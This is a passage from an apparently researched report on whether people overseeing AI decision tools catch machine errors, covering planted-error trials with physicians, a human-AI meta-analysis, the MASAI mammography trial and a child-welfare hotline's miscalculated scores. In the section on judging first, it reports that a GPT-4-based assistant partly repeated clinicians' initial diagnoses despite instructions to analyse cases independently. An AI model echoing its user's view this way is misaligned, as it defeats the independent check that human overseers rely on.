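| Information and recommendations against information only | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 here means that accuracy rises from about 56% without AI to about 70%, not that participants make 80% more correct decisions. The odds of being right without AI were 1.27 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.80 gives 2.29 to 1. Raw accuracy with recommendations was slightly lower, at 64% for final answers given during the report and 68% for those given afterwards.

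The direct comparison between recommendations and information alone, in the last row, was inconclusive. Information alone may also help, but the experiment may have been too small to detect it, with only 204 decisions made with information alone and 204 without AI, compared with 408 with recommendations. The gain from recommendations was larger for borderline decisions (odds ratio 2.23, interval 1.29 to 3.87). Neither kind of support measurably slowed people down.

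The recommendations changed few answers. In 134 of the 408 decisions, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the other 274, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one only 16 times, once after a wrong recommendation.

Final answers given during the report were right 64% of the time in the condition with recommendations and 55% of the time with information only, although the two displays were identical until the report ended. Part of this gap arises because an answer that someone later changed no longer counts as an early one. But counting all 16 corrected answers as early mistakes would lower the 64% only to about 61%. The rest may be chance, or participants may have concentrated harder when they expected a recommendation. Either way, the odds ratio of 1.80 probably overstates the effect of the advice itself.

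Mastrianni and colleagues found that wrong recommendations did little visible harm. Accuracy did not differ significantly between decisions with right and wrong recommendations (p = 0.47). Participants saw a wrong recommendation before finishing 71 decisions. They answered 36 of these correctly and 34 incorrectly, and ran out of time on one. Only two of the wrong answers replaced a right one. This result looks very different from that of the icing experiment, most likely because participants had usually made up their minds before the advice arrived. The timing of a recommendation may therefore matter as much as whether the machine gives one. This favours having officials record a view first, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, although the advice would then also correct fewer mistakes.

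Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and some valued being made to stop and think when the advice differed from their own view. Twelve ignored the recommendations, partly because they did not know how the system had been trained. Participants worried much less about the information display, which one surgical resident called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that a summary can also mislead, by stressing the wrong finding or leaving one out, and that people may check it less critically than a recommendation. They suggest that the display should also show which information nobody has collected yet.

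The experiment could not measure that danger, because the researchers planted errors only in the recommendations. Better evidence comes from the pilots with wrong status displays, who did worse than pilots with no display. A design that limits the machine to analysis therefore still needs some check on that analysis.

### Supporting the process of deciding

Some researchers want machines to help throughout a decision instead of proposing an answer. In this approach, called process-oriented support, the machine organises information as it arrives, and any recommendation comes late, to confirm or challenge a view the person has already formed. Mastrianni and colleagues think their displays worked partly in this way. They also cite an aviation study that compared information-driven support with recommendations, in which pilots disagreed about how useful the recommendations were. Such disagreement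 could cause problems when decisions are shared, because two people in the same cockpit or trauma team may treat the same advice differently.

Withholding the AI's recommendation may also help people learn. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public made decisions about nutrition. Those who received the AI's explanations without its recommendations learned more than those who had no AI. People who received a recommendation after making their own decision showed no such gain. If the same is true of benefits officials, explanations without recommendations might slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. But gains in a short online task are weak evidence about skills people need to keep for years.

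Process support has a drawback when time is short. Waiting for complete information may make a recommendation more accurate, but a trauma team may already be preparing the wrong treatment by the time it arrives. Mastrianni and colleagues propose that the machine could instead estimate how likely a missing test is to change its recommendation, how long the test would take and how the patient might change in the meantime. In a benefits office, software could show an official that one more payslip would probably settle a claim and usually takes a week to arrive. The official would still choose whether to wait. Nobody has yet tested whether such estimates improve decisions.

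### How far a laboratory breakdown resembles an unknown failure

A sudden breakdown is easy to stage and easy to notice. When benefits software crashes, officials know they have to work by hand, though they may no longer be able to. But if the software attaches one claimant's wages to another claimant's file, the screen looks normal, and officials have to notice the error before their skill at working by hand is any use. The correlations of −0.34 and −0.90 describe how people perform after a breakdown they can see, so we can infer very little from them about whether anyone would detect a failure that leaves the machine running.

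Jamieson and Skraaning address this problem in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that definitions of automation failure have been either too narrow or too broad. They distinguish the loss of a function from what they call systemic failures, in which the automation may do exactly what its designers intended but, for example, with false data from a faulty sensor. The mixed-up wages would be a systemic failure. Many unforeseen failures probably are too, since components that each pass their own tests can still fail in combination. Yet a review of 164 studies of driving automation found only two that used a systemic failure.

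Repetition also makes laboratory failures less surprising. Most experiments present several failures in one session, and people often miss the first but get better at detecting later ones. The nuclear crews faced a stuck valve in every scenario, though some never found out how to isolate it. People have not seen an unknown failure before, so averaging their performance over many failures probably overstates how prepared they would be for one.

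Experiments with novices may, however, underestimate experienced staff. In a typical experiment the machine fails at random, so participants cannot learn when it is likely to fail. People who use a system for years learn where it is weak, as the signallers had, and can predict when to step in. But that knowledge comes from past failures, so it is less likely to help with a type of failure that nobody has met.

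A closer test would expose each participant to a single failure, which an outside engineer had devised and kept secret from the displays' designers. It would need far more participants than these experiments had. Suppose 70% of people would notice the failure if the machine only analysed, and 50% if it also recommended an action. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 93 people in each group. They would also have to repeat the test with several failures, because any single one might be easier to notice under one design.

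## Experiments on whether human deciders catch machine errors

A boundary that leaves every decision to a person stops the machine's errors only if that person notices them. Several experiments test whether people do notice, by keeping this arrangement and varying how often the machine is right. Most participants are doctors, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

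In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong. The physicians had no warning of these changes, so for them this was close to an unknown failure.

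The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The machine was wrong on every recording in the last block, so the physicians overrode 58% of its errors there. Half the recordings were normal and half abnormal, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

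Half of the physicians judged each recording before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing and expected it to help. In the last block, this group was right on 52% of recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The reported spread of scores implies that the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that judging first did not help much, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

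This group's first answers, given without the machine, did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. In the last block, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. The machine was always wrong in that block, so every change towards its recommendation replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The physicians' confidence in their first answers also fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the machine.

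Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, though experience made no measurable difference. All participants heard the blocks in the same order, and no group worked with a machine that stayed reliable. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation because the first answers stayed steady. A doctor at a bedside could also examine the patient, which might reveal more than a recording.

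### Why deferring can be reasonable

It is tempting to call these physicians careless, but on any single recording they may have been acting sensibly. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone and believes that the machine is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two should disagree on 27% of recordings:

0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.27

The machine would be right in 89% of disagreements (0.24 of 0.27), so a physician who believes the advertised accuracy should usually defer to it.

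Several recordings together are much more informative than one. Once the machine is always wrong, this physician disagrees with it on 75% of recordings. If the machine were 96% accurate, seven or more disagreements in ten recordings would occur less than 1% of the time. Someone who counted disagreements would therefore have good reason to suspect a fault by the end of the last block, but might never suspect one if they considered each recording separately.

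Software can count disagreements if people record their own judgment before they see the machine's output. An office could then investigate whenever the disagreement rate jumps, even if no official has noticed a problem. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. The count would still miss failures that lead the person and the machine to the same wrong answer.

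### Language-model advice with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left one group's recommendations unaltered and put deliberate errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

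Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors. If the other half did no harm, the unadjusted loss in reasoning score was about 23 points on the cases with errors.

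Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who receives another patient's blood test will also diagnose less well, and nobody calls that automation bias. The trial's design does not rule this out. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, so any harm from bad advice counts as bias by definition. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from AI helping the error-free group rather than harming the other.

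One way to separate the two explanations is to give people the same advice under different labels. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues did this with chest X-rays in *Do as AI say* (2021). Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse whichever label it carried. The researchers concluded in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* (Springer Nature Communities) that physicians could not effectively filter out the inaccurate advice.

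The objection therefore seems right about the name, but it does little to defend the boundary, which needs a person to catch wrong output whatever the psychological cause of a miss. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy. If people are vulnerable to bad advice from any source, warnings about AI will probably do less than a second source of facts, such as a telephone call to the claimant. The heart-sound study is also harder to explain away than Qazi's trial, because some physicians in it abandoned correct answers they had already reached from the same recording.

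Experience gives partial protection against machine errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were right, which established its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

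### Outcomes that contradict the machine

Someone who cannot see an error in a single case might still detect it from the outcomes of many. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians recruited online. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. After each decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered.

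In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
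|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The label affected which evidence physicians collected. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they saw very little of what happened without the drug. But a lack of evidence cannot fully explain their ratings. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. Treated and untreated patients were equally likely to recover, but the physicians still rated the drug 47.

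People often credit a treatment when both treatment and recovery are common, with or without a machine, so the AI does not explain the belief that a useless drug worked. It explains only the gap of roughly 20 points between the two labels. Even that gap may not be specific to AI, because Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users without explicitly attributing the labels to an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, the physicians' attitudes to AI made no measurable difference to how often they gave the drug.

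The task was artificial. Physicians had no patient histories and were not told whether the classifier was experimental or validated. Vinas and colleagues think a warning might have made the physicians weigh the outcomes more heavily. Still, triage in a benefits office could create the same problem. If the software flags half of all claims at random, and officials open 90% of the flagged claims and 10% of the others, they will find about nine times as many errors among the flagged claims, and the flags will seem accurate even though they are random.

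### When a person and a machine do better together

The experiments so far show what happens when the machine is wrong, but whether a person improves the overall result also depends on what they do when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

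The effect sizes below are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, which allows experiments with different scales to be combined. People and machines together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is a higher standard. An office that would otherwise rely on officials alone might therefore well make better decisions by adding the machine. Keeping the officials might make decisions worse if the machine is better than they are and could take over the whole decision.

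The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One team found both results using the same type of display and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%.

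Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A little algebra shows how good they have to be. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The accuracy of the pair is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

The person therefore improves on the machine only if

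*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If a machine is right 73% of the time, people who review its answers must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one, or they will lower accuracy. For a machine that is right 98% of the time, the ratio is 49. In the bird task, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the machine was right on 90% of recordings and the physicians on 81%. The physicians must therefore have overruled at least 9.5% of the machine's right answers.

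This makes supervision harder as machines improve, even if the person's skill stays the same. The meta-analysis covers systems from 2023 and earlier. Models have become much better since, so more tasks probably now fall in the group where the combination loses.

The analysis is large, but little of its evidence concerns controlled boundaries. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and usually both had worked out a complete answer. Only three experiments divided a task in advance and assigned some parts to the person and others to the AI. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the analysis only partly explains why.

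### Whether feedback changes the result

Participants in these experiments may have had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues checked this by re-examining the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

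Results were somewhat better when participants got feedback (*g* = 0.12) than when they did not (*g* = −0.17), though the evidence for a difference was tentative. The difference was clearer in experiments where the AI explained its answers. In those, *g* was 0.30 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) with feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without it. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether to believe them.

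The idea is plausible, but no experiment in the set varied only the feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The favourable combination is also based on only 24 results.

Vinas's physicians, who treated imaginary patients, got feedback 60 times and hardly benefited. The kind of feedback probably explains much of this. They learned only whether a patient recovered, which depends partly on luck, and never what would have happened under the other choice, whereas the participants Berger and colleagues describe learned the right answer. Berger and colleagues also warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. A benefits official often gets no feedback on a wrong refusal, but an office could supply some by having a second team investigate a random sample of decisions from scratch and report its answers to the officials who made those decisions.

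### What human authority costs

If the machine is the more accurate decider, letting a person make the final decision can lower average accuracy. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that the investor Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar argument in August 2026. They expect AI alone to outperform physicians, with or without AI assistance. Two of the three have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the meta-analysis supports their argument.

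Average accuracy is the wrong measure if the boundary is meant to stop rare disasters. A person who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse may still be worth including, depending on how much worse those decisions become and whether the person does stop disasters.

In one office from the theoretical example, officials correct 40% of the machine's errors and overturn 1% of its correct outputs. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, they add a net 180 errors per 100,000 claims. But if an unforeseen fault made the machine wrongly refuse 10,000 claims and officials caught half of them, they would prevent 5,000 wrongful refusals each time the fault occurred. If the office decides 100,000 claims a year and every error counts equally, letting officials overrule the machine does more good than harm when such a fault would occur more often than about once every 28 years.

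That frequency is unknown for a fault nobody has thought of. The assumption that officials would catch half is also generous. The heart-sound physicians overrode 58% of recommendations when the machine was wrong every time, but a fault that affects one claim in 50 would give officials far fewer clues. They might also be less watchful with a machine that rarely errs. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) sees the same risk for clinicians. Experiments in which a third or half of the advice is wrong could therefore overstate how many errors people would catch in ordinary work. But people at work have more information than a written case provides, and some staff who use deployed systems have noticed faulty scores.

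An office could let officials override the machine only where they have a fact that it lacked, and require them to record that fact. This should reduce the number of correct answers they overturn while still letting them correct some of the machine's errors. But an official who senses that something is wrong and cannot yet say what would be unable to override the machine, which could matter most in unforeseen cases. Allowing that official to pause the claim and ask for a second opinion would be a reasonable compromise.

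### Judging first

Having people commit to a view before they see the machine's is probably the most popular remedy, and the earlier experiment with trauma clinicians seemed to favour it, but the direct tests are disappointing. Committing first did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound study. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders among 70 American clinicians using a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could easily be chance. Both scores beat the 75% for clinicians using conventional resources, but neither beat the AI alone, which averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would most affect a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than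 those who committed first (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI partly repeated the clinician's answer when the clinician went first. They had instructed it to analyse each case independently, but it could read that answer. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. An office can avoid this quite easily by having the software finish its analysis before it receives the official's view, and keeping the result hidden until then.

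The most favourable evidence comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on pictures of skin conditions. Final accuracy did not depend on whether participants saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. But the researchers report that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. Among physicians who received explanations from a language model, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first.

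That measure reflects lack of skill as well as deference. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were wrong on every case where the AI was wrong. Without help, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and each physician saw two or three cases with a wrong AI answer. At that accuracy, roughly three in four would have gotten all of those cases wrong even if they had ignored the AI.

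The case for judging first now rests more on its side effects than on better decisions. It produces the record of disagreements that can expose a failing machine, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may preserve diagnostic skill, but it takes more time per case.

### Explanations

In the same dermatology experiments, explanations from a language model helped members of the public most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Participants' accuracy at telling melanoma from a harmless mole rose by 13.4 points with right advice and fell by 21.1 points with wrong advice. When they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The AI was right on 10 of every 12 pictures, so explanations produced the larger average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8. On these figures, they would keep that advantage as long as the AI was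 right more than about 58% of the time. An office that judged explanations by average accuracy would therefore adopt them, and its staff would become worse at catching the AI's errors.

Physicians appeared to resist wrong advice, whether or not it came with explanations. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their expertise, and medical students did rely on the AI more on the same task. But the physicians were right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much, which may partly explain why they seemed resistant.

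Other trials of explanations have had mixed results. Michigan Engineering describes an earlier trial in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, and half of the clinicians saw explanations of the AI's decisions. A physician outside the study noted in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from systematically biased predictions. By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a benefit among 101 radiologists. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis, and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses.

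A radiologist can check each step of an argument against the image, while a member of the public mostly cannot. This difference would explain much of the disagreement and fits Berger's finding about feedback. It suggests giving benefits officials explanations that point to something they can check, such as the date on a wage record, rather than a fluent paragraph about why the claim looks suspicious.

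### Training and nudges

Qazi's physicians had all taken the 20-hour course, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The course was not enough to prevent this, but it may have helped. The trial could not test that because it had no untrained group. A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also trained all 60 of its participants. According to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk on a series of such studies, the studies show that language models can improve diagnosis but that physicians remain vulnerable when the models err. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train half of the participants and give everyone the same flawed advice.

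Nudges have produced the best result so far. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

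The researchers tested both parts together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Besides nudging physicians, the traffic light gave them new information about which recommendations to doubt. Its colour came from the average rating that three other language models, from different families, gave each recommendation.

Deliberate errors are probably easy for such a panel to spot, because ChatGPT did not make them. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that other models are more likely to miss a mistake that a model makes naturally. The light could then be green on a wrong answer, and a physician who had learned to rely on it might check less than one who had no light. A fairer test would use errors the model made naturally and report separately how physicians did on the cases that the panel also got wrong.

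## Trials and observation of systems in use

Researchers who study systems in use must rely on the errors that occur, rather than planting them. The main studies come from cancer screening, GP surgeries, a child-welfare hotline, bail courts and endoscopy clinics. In each setting, the system scores, flags or recommends, and a person decides.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

In the largest trial, MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, AI software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score but first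 looked at each scan without the marks, according to the interim safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023).

The software therefore determined how many people looked at each scan, and a radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back for tests. The table shows where radiologists found cancers among the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

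| AI score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| None (software failed) | Two | 306 | 0 | – |

Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the group that used the software and 83,231 in a control group of almost the same size, a reduction of 44.3%. When the software failed to give a score, the scan was given ordinary double reading, so this kind of failure was visible and had a planned fallback.

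A radiologist reading scans with scores of 1 to 7 will find one cancer in about 5,000 scans and knows from the score to expect very few. This seems like the kind of watching for rare events that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. Lång and colleagues chose to show the scores because they expected low scores to make radiologists less prone to false alarms and high scores to make them more alert. DWP, by contrast, hid risk ratings from its staff. The radiologists did not always act on high scores. They had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 189 of 490. Of those 189 women, 136 had cancer.

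The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

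### What non-inferiority establishes

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The interval-cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below 1.20, so the AI method met the criterion for non-inferiority.

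The trial results do not show that AI-supported mammography screening reduced interval cancers. Diagnoses were 12% lower with AI, but a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless reports that AI caused the reduction. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls it non-significant.

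The margin is also a value judgment, because Lång and colleagues chose it by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload. A 20% increase over the control group's rate would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. A screening service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably want a stricter margin.

The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers found with AI correspond to cancers in the control group that were not diagnosed within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case the AI group benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have harmed anyone. The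 interim analysis gives some reason for concern about this, since radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. In situ cancers have not invaded the surrounding tissue, and some never do.

A person read every scan in MASAI, so the trial doesn't test software that clears women by itself. It counted missed cancers, which are a known type of failure, but it also offers some indirect evidence about unknown failure modes because the count includes missed cancers whatever the cause. If the software had an unsuspected tendency to give low scores to one kind of tumour, and the single radiologist missed it too, the tumour would be among the 82 interval cancers once a doctor diagnosed it. The count therefore limits how much harm of this kind all such causes together could have done. The limit is loose, because a fault that caused five of the 82 cancers would not have been noticeable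 in the results.

The limit also applies only to the system the researchers tested, which was one version of the software with one make of scanner and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. The developers had calibrated the software to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but in the interim analysis 21% scored 1 and only 7.2% scored 10. Fewer women than expected therefore got a second reader, although nobody had changed the rule. A software update can also move the boundary. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. The two versions hardly differed on interval cancers.

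In Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026), outside radiologists point out that the trial covered only one round of screening and that in the United States usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Many Swedish regions have already started to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could make radiologists rely too much on the AI over time, so the trial's results may not describe how radiologists work in five years.

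### AI stethoscopes in British surgeries

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 205 British GP practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to continue as usual. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals and flags possible heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) or valve disease. Because it can only flag patients, it has no effect unless doctors use it, and the trial's protocol left that to their discretion.

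After a year, practices with the AI stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure no more often than practices without it (rate ratio 0.94, 95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that 70% of the practices with the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently. Kelshiker blamed extra steps in appointments and poor links with patient records. Two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it.

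In a second analysis, much more favourable to the device, patients whom doctors examined with it were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as apparently similar patients in the control practices. The statistician Thomas Lumley, in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), objects that this comparison is no longer randomised. It also left out about half of the patients examined with the device, because the researchers could not link their records.

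Low use explains part of the gap between the two results. Doctors recorded 12,725 examinations for 701,933 registered patients, fewer than one for every 50. If each examination involved a different patient at average risk and multiplied that patient's chance of diagnosis by 2.33, total diagnoses would rise by only about 2.4%, which the trial could not reliably detect. But doctors presumably used the device on patients they were worried about. If those patients had five times the average risk, the same effect would have raised total diagnoses by about 12%, well above the 2% upper end of the trial's interval. The device may therefore do less than the second analysis suggests, even when doctors use it.

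In TRICORDER, leaving every decision to doctors also left them free to ignore the device, which limited both the harm and the good it could do. Accuracy tests do not detect this drawback of the boundary.

### Miscalculated scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best field evidence on an unanticipated fault comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to predict whether a child will be the subject of another report or be placed outside the home. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20, which is the highest of the two predictions across all the children in the report. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the case is labeled "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

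For a time after the launch, the tool displayed some wrong scores because live database queries returned zeros for certain inputs. A family with a long history of welfare cases could therefore appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Most were equal or close, but some were far off.

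The workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's launch, but their choices followed the risk score more closely afterwards. Of the reports whose recalculated score put them in the mandatory group, they investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after it.

However, the workers did not follow the wrong scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. Social workers who visited the families also opened a case more often when the displayed score had been too low. In the 11-to-15 band, they opened a case in more than half of the investigations of such reports, compared with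 15% of the other investigations.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that showed the mandatory label and 57% of those that showed it by mistake. Outside the highest band of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

Besides seeing the score, the workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the tool was reading zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. The scores came without explanation, which may have helped or hurt. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

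This is a success for division by stage, but it's not clear that workers recognised the scores as wrong. Workers who formed a view from the call and the records, and gave the score only some weight, would produce the same pattern and limit the damage from a fault without discovering it. They seem to have done that, since De-Arteaga and colleagues say only that displaying the inputs might have led workers to detect the fault.

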